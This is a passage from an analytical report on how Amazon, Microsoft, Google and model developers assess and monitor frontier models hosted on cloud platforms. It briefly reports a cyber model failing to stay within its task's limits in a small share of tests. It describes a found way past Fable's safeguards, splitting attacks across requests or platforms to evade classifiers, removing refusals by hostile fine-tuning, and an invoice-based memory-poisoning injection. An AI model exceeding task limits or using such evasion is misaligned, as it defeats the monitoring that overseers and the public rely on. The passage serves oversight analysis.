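The second assessment, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), used a larger human study and a more realistic cyber test, and again found the model below all three thresholds. Nemesys ran the human study, which had nearly 800 participants, and found that the model gave meaningful help in one area, the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by extending its filters and monitoring for those topics.

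Nova 2.0 Lite solved 10 per cent of 40 capture-the-flag challenges without guidance. In these challenges, a participant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. Nova Pro and Nova Premier had each solved 2.5 per cent, and the improvement was mostly on easy challenges. Evaluators then built a custom agent on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and connected it to Hack The Box, which offers deliberately vulnerable networks for practice. The agent reached the model through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that builders also use to connect tools.

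The evaluators tested the agent on its own, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally with a person helping. The model did well on security concepts but gave no material help in finding and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities. This result should apply to most business agents built on Nova 2.0 Lite, since few have better hacking tools than the tested agent. It would be weaker evidence about the IT department's network-scanning agent if that agent had specialised tools or much more time than the evaluators allowed.

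To test AI research ability, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks that an agent attempts by writing and running code. Nova 2.0 Lite could plan and make changes but often failed to finish. In one task, it kept redesigning a language model and overlooked training it. METR agreed that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out a badly under-powered test, which was an improvement on the first assessment. However, the published account doesn't specify whether the filters were off.

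| | Nova Premier, July 2025 | Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human study of weapons risk | 120 questions, three expert scorers | Nearly 800 participants |
| Hacking challenges solved without guidance | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hands-on cyber test | Guided malware writing; search for unknown vulnerabilities in code | Custom agent attacking practice networks |
| Research tests | RE-Bench; 100 rounds of multi-agent simulation | RE-Bench |
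| Bedrock agent service named in the tests | None | None |

Neither assessment mentions testing AgentCore or any other Bedrock agent service. Amazon's evaluators tested agents they built themselves, so the results apply to a customer's agent only to the extent that it resembles those agents. The 2026 assessment mentions multi-agent stress tests in its introduction but reports no results from them, so there is no newer figure to compare with Nova Premier's 32.2 per cent.

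A builder who uses Gemini or one of Microsoft's own models can read the developer's published results in the same way. The useful details are exactly which version was tested, which tools it had, whether filters were off and whether the test used the platform's own agent service. The version matters particularly for Gemini because not every later version gets a full assessment.

### Nova Act and results that are "indicative"

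Amazon has explicitly extended one set of evaluation results to an agent product, Nova Act. Customers use this service to build agents that operate websites, for instance by filling in forms and clicking buttons. Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, so Krishna and colleagues call their evaluations "also indicative" of that custom model.

The claim is reasonable for knowledge, because a custom version of a model probably knows about as much chemistry as the original, unless the customisation was very unusual. It is weaker for action, because Amazon customised the model for a service in which it controls a browser, and none of the assessment's tests involves completing tasks through a website's interface. Amazon says that early customers' browser workflows built on Nova Act reached 90 per cent reliability. A model that can use websites this dependably might be able to order materials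 or create accounts for an attacker, so an assessment of Nova Act would need to test such tasks.

"Indicative" is also a weaker word than "evaluated". Amazon's framework calls for an evaluation before deployment if the custom version counts as a separate frontier model, but the existing assessment may be enough if Amazon regards it as the same model with minor changes. The framework doesn't explain how to tell these cases apart, and a builder who fine-tunes Nova for a narrow task has to make a similar judgement with less information than Amazon has.

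### From Nova to Ergo

Amazon retired Nova Premier, the model in its first assessment, in September 2026. The same month, Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had entered the public debate over AI safety.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December. Moore reported in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* that Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive who presented it at re:Invent, admitted that "we did go quiet for a little while" and said the company had needed time to retool. AWS had still listed a new Nova speech model in October, but Ergo was a much larger change of direction because Amazon had kept the weights of its Nova models private.

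Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and works only with text, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Amazon designed it for software engineering and for agents that carry out long tasks without supervision. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* says Ergo works with several existing coding agents, including Amazon's Kiro, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Evaluators could therefore test those agents running on Ergo, with little need to guess what people will build with it.

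Ergo is a different model from Nova, so the Nova results are no substitute for testing it. Amazon's benchmarks suggest that Ergo is good at the kind of work agents do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks through the command line, Amazon reports 46.2 per cent for Ergo, compared with 13.1 for GPT-5.5 and 20.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. Ergo was much weaker on Amazon's test of very long tasks, scoring 20.5 against 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. Neither test measures dangerous ability directly, but command-line skill is useful in a cyberattack, so the Terminal-Bench score is a reason to assess Ergo's cyber capabilities.

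Amazon does not appear to have published a framework assessment of Ergo in the days after its release, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The assessment of Nova 2.0 Lite is dated 27 January 2026, eight weeks after AWS documented the model's release on 2 December 2025, and Amazon may take as long with Ergo. It may also have put results in the launch documentation that it promised in its framework. Until builders find such results, they should not assume that Ergo has passed the tests that Nova passed.

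A delay also has worse consequences with Ergo, because Amazon cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If an outside reviewer finds a flaw in a late report on Nova, Amazon can still change or withdraw the model on Bedrock.

### What open weights do to a platform's safeguards

Some of a model's safeguards may be in the service around it rather than in the model itself. According to Amazon's Hiroshima report, the service that runs the first-generation Nova models filters a customer's prompt and may add information, such as a passage from the customer's documents. The model then generates an answer, which the service filters before returning it. Only the generation step uses the model's weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets that step without the rest.

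The download includes only the safeguards Amazon trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests and some resistance to malicious fine-tuning. But anyone with the weights can try to get around these safeguards in private, as many times as they like, and Business Standard reports that Ergo's licence lets users modify and redistribute the model. Users must follow an acceptable use policy, which gives Amazon grounds to object to misuse but does not make misuse impossible.

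Hardware somewhat limits who can run Ergo. Mint reports that the smallest version needs at least four of NVIDIA's GB300 processors and the full version needs sixteen. That excludes someone with a laptop, but it would not stop a well-funded group or anyone able to rent the equipment. According to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026), companies that run or fine-tune their own copy are responsible for its security and data protection.

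Amazon responded to the radiological finding for Nova 2.0 Lite with better filters and more monitoring. This was a sensible remedy because customers could reach the model only through Amazon's services. If Ergo had shown the same weakness, those measures would have protected people from misuse of Ergo on Bedrock, but not from misuse of a copy on a private server.

Amazon's framework was evidently written with closed models in mind. It describes security measures that stop unauthorised people from obtaining a model's weights or removing its guardrails, but its main text has no separate rule for weights that Amazon gives away. Google's framework does provide for releasing weights, by letting Google DeepMind accept weaker protection of them if it judges that the benefits of release outweigh the risks.

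Amazon's general promise about thresholds and safeguards still applies to Ergo if Ergo is a frontier model. Since Bedrock's filters can't protect a downloaded copy, Amazon would need to show either that Ergo stays below every threshold without filters, or that its trained refusals withstand determined efforts to remove them. A convincing assessment would test Ergo with filters off, after hostile fine-tuning, and with the tools that agents normally have.

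How much Amazon can do to safeguard the invoice agent depends on where the freight company chooses to run Ergo. If the company runs the agent on Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon can add filters or respond to a newly discovered weakness. If it fine-tunes Ergo and hosts the result in Amazon SageMaker, AWS's service for training and running models, Amazon still controls the servers. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated abuse checks for customised Nova models, so a platform can still check a model after a customer fine-tunes it. If the company downloads Ergo and runs it in its own data centre, the company is responsible for any filtering, monitoring or later repair.

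## Who assesses another firm's model when a cloud company hosts it

If the freight company builds its invoice agent on Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic or OpenAI does the main assessment for severe risks. Each tests its models under its own framework, and the host's framework probably doesn't require a second test. But some of a developer's safeguards have to keep working while customers use the model, and on Bedrock, Foundry or Google's platform, the model runs on the host's servers rather than the developer's.

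### How a developer's safeguards reach another cloud

Apart from the refusals trained into a model, its safeguards require someone to operate classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content), store customers' requests to spot patterns of misuse, and control accounts so that customers can be suspended. On a cloud platform, the host normally does this, so the developer needs the host's cooperation.

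These added safeguards can affect how widely a model is offered. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which AWS (2026) described as the same model without the safety classifiers. AWS offered Fable to all its customers but Mythos only to a small group that already had access to a preview. Fable's classifiers also work on Bedrock. In the post *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, writes that requests that trigger Fable's guardrails go instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

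### Claude Fable and promises not to keep data

Many businesses use AI services only if the provider agrees not to store their prompts or the model's answers. This arrangement, called zero data retention, conflicts with how Anthropic monitors its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of retention for Fable, Mythos and future models with similar capabilities, "on every platform where these models are offered". AWS (2026) confirms that Fable 5.1 is a Covered Model.

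Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. Someone who looked at each request separately and then deleted it could easily miss the pattern.

AWS deals with the conflict by making retention a condition of using Fable. A Bedrock customer can choose a retention setting for its whole account in one region or for a single project. If a customer with zero retention calls Fable, Bedrock rejects the request with an error, according to AWS's *Data retention*. To use Fable, the freight company would have to let AWS store its prompts and outputs and let AWS staff review them, but it could limit that permission to the invoice project. Other models in the project would keep their own rules, so AWS would still store nothing from Opus 4.8.

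On Bedrock, AWS watches for misuse of Fable. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it, and may have people review anything a classifier flags. The retention page more broadly allows AWS to review "any request". Anthropic doesn't receive the data, but it makes human review a condition of access to the model and decides which customers can have zero retention.

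When Fable launched on 9 June, AWS required customers to opt in to data sharing, using a setting named for sharing with the model's provider. InfoQ (2026) reported on a way for security teams to block that setting across an organisation. AWS now calls the setting a legacy option and says it shares no content with developers.

The change better protects customers' confidentiality but may make some attacks harder to detect. Retained data from Google's platform stays in Google's cloud, just as Bedrock's stays in AWS. An attacker who split the work between the two platforms would leave part of the evidence with each company, and each part alone might not look suspicious enough to flag. In Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention for each Azure subscription. Anthropic's policy does not specify who reviews flagged material on Google's or Microsoft's platform, so a builder has to check the host's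 documentation.

Some customers, particularly in regulated industries, could not accept an AI provider retaining their records, so Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for them in September 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security staff then have to investigate them. Anthropic plans equivalent controls on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

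The scheme should suit a bank worried about stolen passwords or a dishonest employee. It would work badly if the organisation were the attacker, because the alerts would go to the people responsible for the attack. That is probably rare, because Anthropic offers the scheme only to eligible customers.

The temporary arrangement is harder to defend. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable. On Bedrock, this lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic argues in the same announcement that detecting abuse effectively requires storing data long enough to compare activity across time and accounts. By that reasoning, monitoring of some of Fable's largest customers has been inadequate for months. These customers may be trustworthy, but someone else could use their accounts, and Anthropic lists stolen corporate credentials among the abuses it has seen.

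### GPT-6 Astra and its terms on Bedrock

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk. OpenAI's launch announcement listed Azure and Bedrock as places to get the model, which became generally available on Bedrock on 8 September. Amazon (2026) told customers they did not have to share data with OpenAI to use Astra.

AWS keeps less of Astra's traffic than of Fable's. For Astra, it retains only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and processes it automatically. Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for zero retention of flagged traffic too.

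| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps to detect abuse | Who or what examines it | Who decides on zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and possibly AWS staff | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's other proprietary models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | AWS, in coordination with OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | No exemption needed |
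| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Exempt from the rule for OpenAI's other models | Nobody under that rule | No exemption needed |

If an attacker split a task into requests that each looked harmless, the classifier might flag none of them, and AWS would have no record to analyse later. Anthropic's policy for Fable is meant to catch such attacks. Astra may be no less safe overall, because OpenAI may rely more on refusals and on blocking requests as they arrive. But the two developers, whose models both have advanced cyber abilities, have reached different conclusions about how much monitoring is necessary, and AWS carries out both policies.

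These rules apply only on Bedrock. A builder who uses Astra through Azure has to check what Microsoft retains and who can see it.

### Who gets OpenAI's cyber models, and who watches them

OpenAI also makes versions of its models for security professionals, who need help with tasks that ordinary models refuse, such as proving that attackers could exploit a flaw. It offers these versions at two levels of access through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for tasks such as authorised break-ins, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). In December 2026, OpenAI announced that eligible Bedrock customers could use GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna through Blue and GPT-6 Cyber through Red. JPMorgan Chase uses OpenAI's cyber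 models on Bedrock to test its defences.

In OpenAI's tests of the previous generation, approval for Red access removed nearly all refusals of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login system, but approval for Blue changed very little. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the Red model, completed 95 per cent of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent through Blue and 1.5 per cent with its standard safeguards (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*).

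OpenAI first decides who is eligible to use GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock. A Bedrock customer must enrol in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and, once approved, ask its AWS account team for access. OpenAI's controls include identity verification, limits on approved uses and legal attestations from the customer. AWS's sales listing for the model, *OpenAI Daybreak Red*, also names OpenAI as the seller. AWS could presumably still turn down a customer OpenAI had approved, but it does not appear to separately assess whether the customer should have a hacking model.

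It is less clear who watches what approved customers do. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, OpenAI raised the cyber risk rating of GPT-6 Cyber from High to Critical and added continuous monitoring for misaligned behaviour. In one test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within the limits of its task 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That is a large improvement, but it still means about one failure in 1,400, and a busy security team could run the model far more often than that.

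The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying a CyberScoop report, says the new safeguards also include more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the terms on Bedrock. When the first Daybreak models arrived there in August, AWS (2026) told customers that neither model required them to share data with OpenAI, that AWS would process flagged traffic automatically, and that they could request zero retention.

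The two could be compatible if the check-in sends OpenAI a warning without any of the customer's content, or if AWS runs the monitoring on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI did not say in its December announcement which of these, if either, applies to GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock. For a model with a Critical rating, a builder's security team should ask before assuming that anyone outside the company would notice a stolen account.

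Anthropic ties special access more closely to monitoring. It approves security users through its Cyber Verification Program. *Real time cyber safeguards* requires data retention for everyone enrolled, except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry customers link their cloud account to an Anthropic account before they apply, so Anthropic knows which cloud customer it is approving. On Bedrock, only customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can enrol.

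### What a host checks for itself

Before listing a model, a host can check that its files are safe to run. Microsoft, for example, scans for malicious code hidden in a model's files and for signs that someone has altered them. Both are real dangers in a catalogue with thousands of entries. But these scans don't measure what the model can do, so a model that gave excellent instructions for making a nerve agent could pass if its files were clean.

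Microsoft previously went much further with OpenAI's models. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures the companies established in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. Staff recorded the risks they had found and how they had tested for them, and the board used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of the model in a particular product.

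Through the board, Microsoft helped assess another firm's models against thresholds before customers could use them, which is close to what the frameworks leave out. However, the board came out of an unusually close partnership, which the companies have since loosened, most recently in April 2026. Microsoft's account of the board is from October 2023, so it doesn't show that the board still reviews OpenAI's models or that Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Anthropic.

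In a more recent example, from June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's testing became public only after the model's release. Amazon called US officials about the finding on 11 June, two days after the launch, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

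The next day the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock. So a developer can withdraw a model from another company's platform, at least when the host cooperates.

Anthropic disputes that the weakness was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with it. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that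 Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. AWS's AI Red Team worked with Anthropic on Fable's protections before the model returned to Bedrock. Herzog wrote that when AWS releases models, it considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to its customers.

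Amazon evidently tested another firm's model well enough to find a weakness that the developer then had to fix. But Amazon's framework did not require this testing, and the company had special reasons to look closely at Fable because it is a major investor in Anthropic and a member of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos for cyber defence. There is little reason to assume that Amazon examines every model on Bedrock as carefully. The published accounts also describe a gap in Fable's safeguards but do not mention Amazon measuring the model against its own thresholds for severe risk.

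Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating weaknesses of this kind. The proposed scale considers how far a weakness takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it would take to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. An agreed scale would let a host that found a flaw tell the developer and the government how urgent it was, and might have prevented much of the confusion in June. But it would not require hosts to look for flaws.

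### Terms that a developer can enforce

Developers can also keep some control through contracts. Under Microsoft's model-specific terms for Foundry, xAI can enforce its own acceptable use policy against a customer who builds on its Grok models, even though the customer's agreement is with Microsoft. Meta and Black Forest Labs have similar rights to enforce the terms for their models. Meta's terms prohibit uses of Llama that risk death or injury, including work on chemical and biological weapons. Black Forest Labs requires customers to filter or review outputs and to monitor their own users for abuse. Mistral's terms also restrict customers' use, but they contain no comparable enforcement clause. A developer can use its enforcement rights only if it learns of a breach, and the host may hold the only records outside the customer's own systems.

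### Open-weight models without a developer behind them

A host can run an open-weight model without any continuing help from its developer. The developer doesn't have to approve the customer or maintain a classifier, and may not know that the customer exists. This can happen even when the developer has a framework. For example, AWS offers OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Bedrock but exempts them from the data retention it applies to OpenAI's proprietary models. The exemption is understandable because attackers can avoid retention on Bedrock by downloading the weights, although there may be quite a few who don't.

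If the developer has no framework, perhaps nobody has promised to assess the model for severe risks. Independent researchers or a government institute may have tested it, so a builder can look for their results. Neither the catalogue listing nor the host's reputation is a substitute for those results.

The host would be well placed to assess another firm's model. It has the complete weights of an open-weight model and could run the same tests on it that Amazon ran on Nova. With a proprietary model, it may need the developer's permission to remove safeguards or try hostile fine-tuning. The obstacles are cost and the lack of any obligation to test, especially for a catalogue that adds models every few weeks.

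Anthropic's response to the Fable dispute suggests that the gap already matters for cyber risk. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight family that AWS also offers, was among the models that reproduced Amazon's results. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the findings were minor, and matching Fable on one set of vulnerabilities does not make Kimi its equal. Still, if the result is right, an open-weight model could already do the specific things that led the government to act against Fable. In a related complaint, some security researchers say Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch.

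A host can add protection that the developer did not provide. In 2023, Microsoft turned on its content filters by default for Meta's Llama 2 models on its platform. The filters helped guard against intentional misuse and the models' own mistakes, but they were not an assessment of the models.

AWS describes the choice of model on its platform as "decoupled from security infrastructure". That is true of controls such as access permissions, which a customer can keep when it changes models, but monitoring for misuse depends on the model. If the freight company moved its invoice agent from Fable to an open-weight model to save money, the agent could keep the same tools and permission to cancel payments, but AWS would no longer have to keep the 30-day record that Anthropic requires for Fable.

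## The responsible-AI standards that govern the platforms

The agent-building platform is the cloud company's own product, whichever model the freight company chooses. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each govern such products with internal rules, often called responsible-AI standards. These rules apply to AI across the company, from image generators to customer-service agents, and cover a wider range of harms than a frontier safety framework does, including discrimination, loss of privacy and ordinary unreliability.

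Microsoft discloses much more than Amazon or Google. It describes its reviews in some detail and publishes how many it carries out. Amazon and Google mostly publish principles and guidance, so it is hard to tell what their teams must do before launching a new platform feature.

### Microsoft's rebuilt Standard

Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019. Microsoft (2022) published the second version, which AGORA's *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2* summarises as requiring impact assessments, continuing evaluation, human oversight and clear documentation of what a system can and cannot do. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and, over the next two years, issued guidance on agents, long-term memory and models that operate a computer.

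Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. The main public account of the new version, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (1 September 2026), explains how the Standard is organised but doesn't list its individual requirements. Microsoft released the full text of the Standard in 2022 but does not appear to have done so for the new version.

The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter applies to Microsoft's own technology in three layers: models (such as MAI-Thinking-1), platform services (such as Foundry Agent Service) and applications (such as Microsoft 365 Copilot). The Deployer Chapter is new, and applies when Microsoft offers another firm's finished AI application to its own employees or to outside users. For example, Microsoft's recruiters would have to follow it if they started using another company's interview-scheduling assistant.

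The Developer Chapter's core requirements apply at every layer, while its scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can therefore add a rule about agents without rewriting the rest. It reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while preparing the new version, so it probably wrote some of the requirements in anticipation of regulation.

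### What a platform team has to do

Copilot Studio is harder to place in these layers than Foundry Agent Service. Microsoft calls it a "low-code platform" and names it alongside Foundry as one of its platforms, but also notes that products at several layers let customers build agents. Whichever layer it belongs to, Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product, so the Developer Chapter should apply to it.

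The first core requirement is to "know" the technology. A team must determine which capabilities and uses of its product would call for extra checks, then identify, measure and reduce the risks. For agents, Microsoft has introduced a form of threat modelling, in which engineers work out how someone might abuse a product before it is released. They look for misuse of tools, agents that gain permissions they should not have, false memories planted by an attacker, and agents that interfere with one another. Microsoft's security rules for developers, which the company keeps in line with the Standard, also cover agent identities, access control, logging and reliable ways to shut an agent down.

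Memory is a good example of why a platform needs its own review. In autumn 2025 Microsoft added long-term memory to Foundry Agent Service, and Microsoft's *Principles and approach* presents the launch as a case study in assessing the service's risks before release. Suppose a dishonest carrier hides a line in an invoice telling the freight company's agent to remember that the carrier's fuel surcharges are already approved. The agent might approve false charges for months. A feature like this would probably not prompt a new assessment under any of the three frontier frameworks, but the Standard required the team responsible for it to deal with the risk.

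Platform teams also have to document their products. Since January 2026 Microsoft has published 20 cards for platforms and applications, which describe what a product does, its limits, its safety features and what customers should do themselves. Its older transparency notes serve a similar purpose. In the note for Foundry's agent service, Microsoft advises particular care where an agent's actions are irreversible or highly consequential, and gives finance as an example. That advice is relevant to an agent that can cancel payments.

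Microsoft has not published a separate list of requirements for the platform layer, so an outsider can't tell, for instance, whether Foundry must pass a particular test for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) or how many combinations of tools the team must try. The memory case shows that platform features go through the process, but gives little evidence of how demanding the process is for each one.

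### Which reviews can stop a launch

Microsoft employees who want to release a generative AI product answer a few factual questions about it, and an internal system directs them to the requirements that apply. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases this way, and 30 per cent of them involved agents.

Some products also get a Sensitive Use review from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do one of three things:

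- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that ranks patients for healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict someone's human rights.

The office handled more than 450 of these cases in the same year, about a quarter of all cases submitted since 2019. More than 30 per cent concerned agents, computer-use models or autonomy in office software.

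Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in Microsoft 365, went through a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. Microsoft's AI Red Team and the reviewers identified prompt injection, harmful content and unreliability as the main risks. The product team ran its own tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork now needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

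This is close to the review that the freight company might want for its invoice agent, which could also take damaging actions because of a misleading document. Whether the agent would get such a review depends on who builds it. Nearly 30 per cent of the year's Sensitive Use cases, or about 135, were systems that Microsoft's staff built for particular customers. Microsoft puts such work under the Developer Chapter. If the freight company paid Microsoft to build the invoice agent, the Microsoft team would have to follow the Standard, and Microsoft's reviewers might ask that the agent get approval before cancelling each payment.

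If the freight company's own staff built an identical agent in Foundry, the Standard would apply to Foundry but would not require Microsoft to look at the agent. Microsoft's transparency note makes the customer responsible for complying with the laws and safety standards relevant to its agents. In separate guidance, Microsoft says it takes operational responsibility for all of a finished product such as Microsoft Copilot, including its plug-ins. On a developer platform such as Azure AI, it says it shares responsibility with the customer for designing and tuning the model and integrating it with other systems.

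Microsoft doesn't identify who has the final word on launching a disputed product. Its Office of Responsible AI defines a list of restricted uses, and according to Microsoft's account of the Deployer Chapter, deployments in those categories "cannot proceed". A Sensitive Use can go ahead after review, sometimes with extra conditions. Microsoft also describes central checks before release and a Responsible AI Council, led by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. It doesn't give the number of launches its reviewers have refused or delayed, so the count of 450 reviews isn't enough to judge how strict the process is.

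How independent the reviewers are depends on the product's risk. In its April 2025 submission to the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme, Microsoft said that its central AI Red Team manually attacks products designated as high risk. Product teams generally test their own lower-risk products this way, and the company checks the results when deciding whether a product is ready to launch. The submission predates the rebuilt Standard, so the details may have changed.

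### Whether hosting a model counts as deploying it

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* places frontier models within a broader AI governance programme, which Microsoft says applies to all AI models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft". This may address the problem of hosted models. If offering Claude on Foundry counts as deployment, the broader programme would apply to Claude even though the framework probably doesn't.

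Microsoft uses "deploy" in two ways. In its transparency report, it describes tests it ran "before deploying MAI-Image-2 on Foundry in public preview". By that usage, Microsoft deploys any model it puts on Foundry, including Claude. But elsewhere in the report, Microsoft says that customers can deploy MAI-Image-2 in their applications through Foundry, which makes the customer the deployer. The framework's phrase "developed and deployed" is also ambiguous, because it could mean only models that Microsoft has both developed and deployed.

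The chapters of the Standard are a better guide, since they determine which requirements a team has to follow. Claude on Foundry doesn't fit either chapter's description. The Developer Chapter concerns Microsoft's own technology, but Anthropic developed Claude. The Deployer Chapter concerns other firms' applications, whereas Claude on Foundry is a model that customers use to build applications. The web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the Deployer Chapter in the same terms and doesn't mention hosted models.

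The Standard could still affect Claude indirectly. Microsoft's definition of platform services includes services that work with models from partners and other third parties, and the company says its inventories of models and services help it review the components of its products. When the Foundry team assesses whether its agent service resists prompt injection, it would make sense to test the service with the models customers choose. Microsoft would then learn something about how Claude behaves in Foundry, but this would not amount to a review of Claude.

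Microsoft also appears not to fully review every model it hosts. It carried out about 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year, covering products and features across the whole company, while one estimate put Foundry's catalogue alone at more than 11,000 models. The comparison is rough because Microsoft added many of those models in earlier years and some may need only a brief check.

The Developer Chapter does apply when Microsoft builds another firm's model into its own application. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can use both Microsoft's models and third-party ones, and the chapter covers it whichever model it uses. The same Claude model could therefore be part of a detailed Microsoft review in one product but have no clear place in the Standard when a customer selects it from Foundry's catalogue.

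### Amazon's eight dimensions

Amazon Web Services organises its responsible-AI programme around eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. For the invoice agent, veracity would concern whether it reads the invoices correctly, controllability whether staff can monitor and correct it, and explainability whether they can find out why it disputed a charge.

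Amazon wants its AI to have these qualities, but it has not published a procedure like Microsoft's that connects them to a launch decision. The nearest equivalent is the company-wide security and safety review, which Bedrock also has to pass. Presumably a project that fails can't launch, but Amazon doesn't publish the criteria, how many projects fail, or which body decides hard cases.

Amazon's documents are much more informative about its own models. In its October 2025 report to the Hiroshima process, Amazon describes itself as "both a developer and deployer of AI", but most of the report covers only Nova. Amazon tests Nova on public and private datasets and on tasks that resemble likely customer uses. It also uses people and automated systems to red-team the model for fairness, privacy and accuracy as well as safety and security. Amazon publishes the results and the model's intended uses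 in AI Service Cards.

Bedrock appears in that report mainly as the service through which customers get Nova. Amazon explains how Bedrock protects customers' data but describes no tests of Bedrock as a platform for building agents, or of the other firms' models available on it. When asked how it classifies AI risks, Amazon refers to the thresholds in its frontier framework, which apply only to models it developed. Amazon distinguishes two roles, developer and deployer. Neither obviously covers a host, and the same is true of Microsoft's two chapters.

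A builder who chooses Claude or GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock therefore has to rely on the developer's equivalent of a Service Card and on Amazon's general assurances about the platform.

### Google's principles and its security framework

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. The original version listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google rewrote the principles in February 2025 and removed the list. It now commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with appropriate human oversight, testing and safeguards.

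Of the three companies' public principles, Google's old list came closest to a flat refusal to work on weapons, although it restricted what Google would build, not how capable its models could become. Under the present wording, staff weigh benefits against risks. That could lead them to withhold a dangerous product, but the wording contains no specific prohibition that an outsider could hold Google to.

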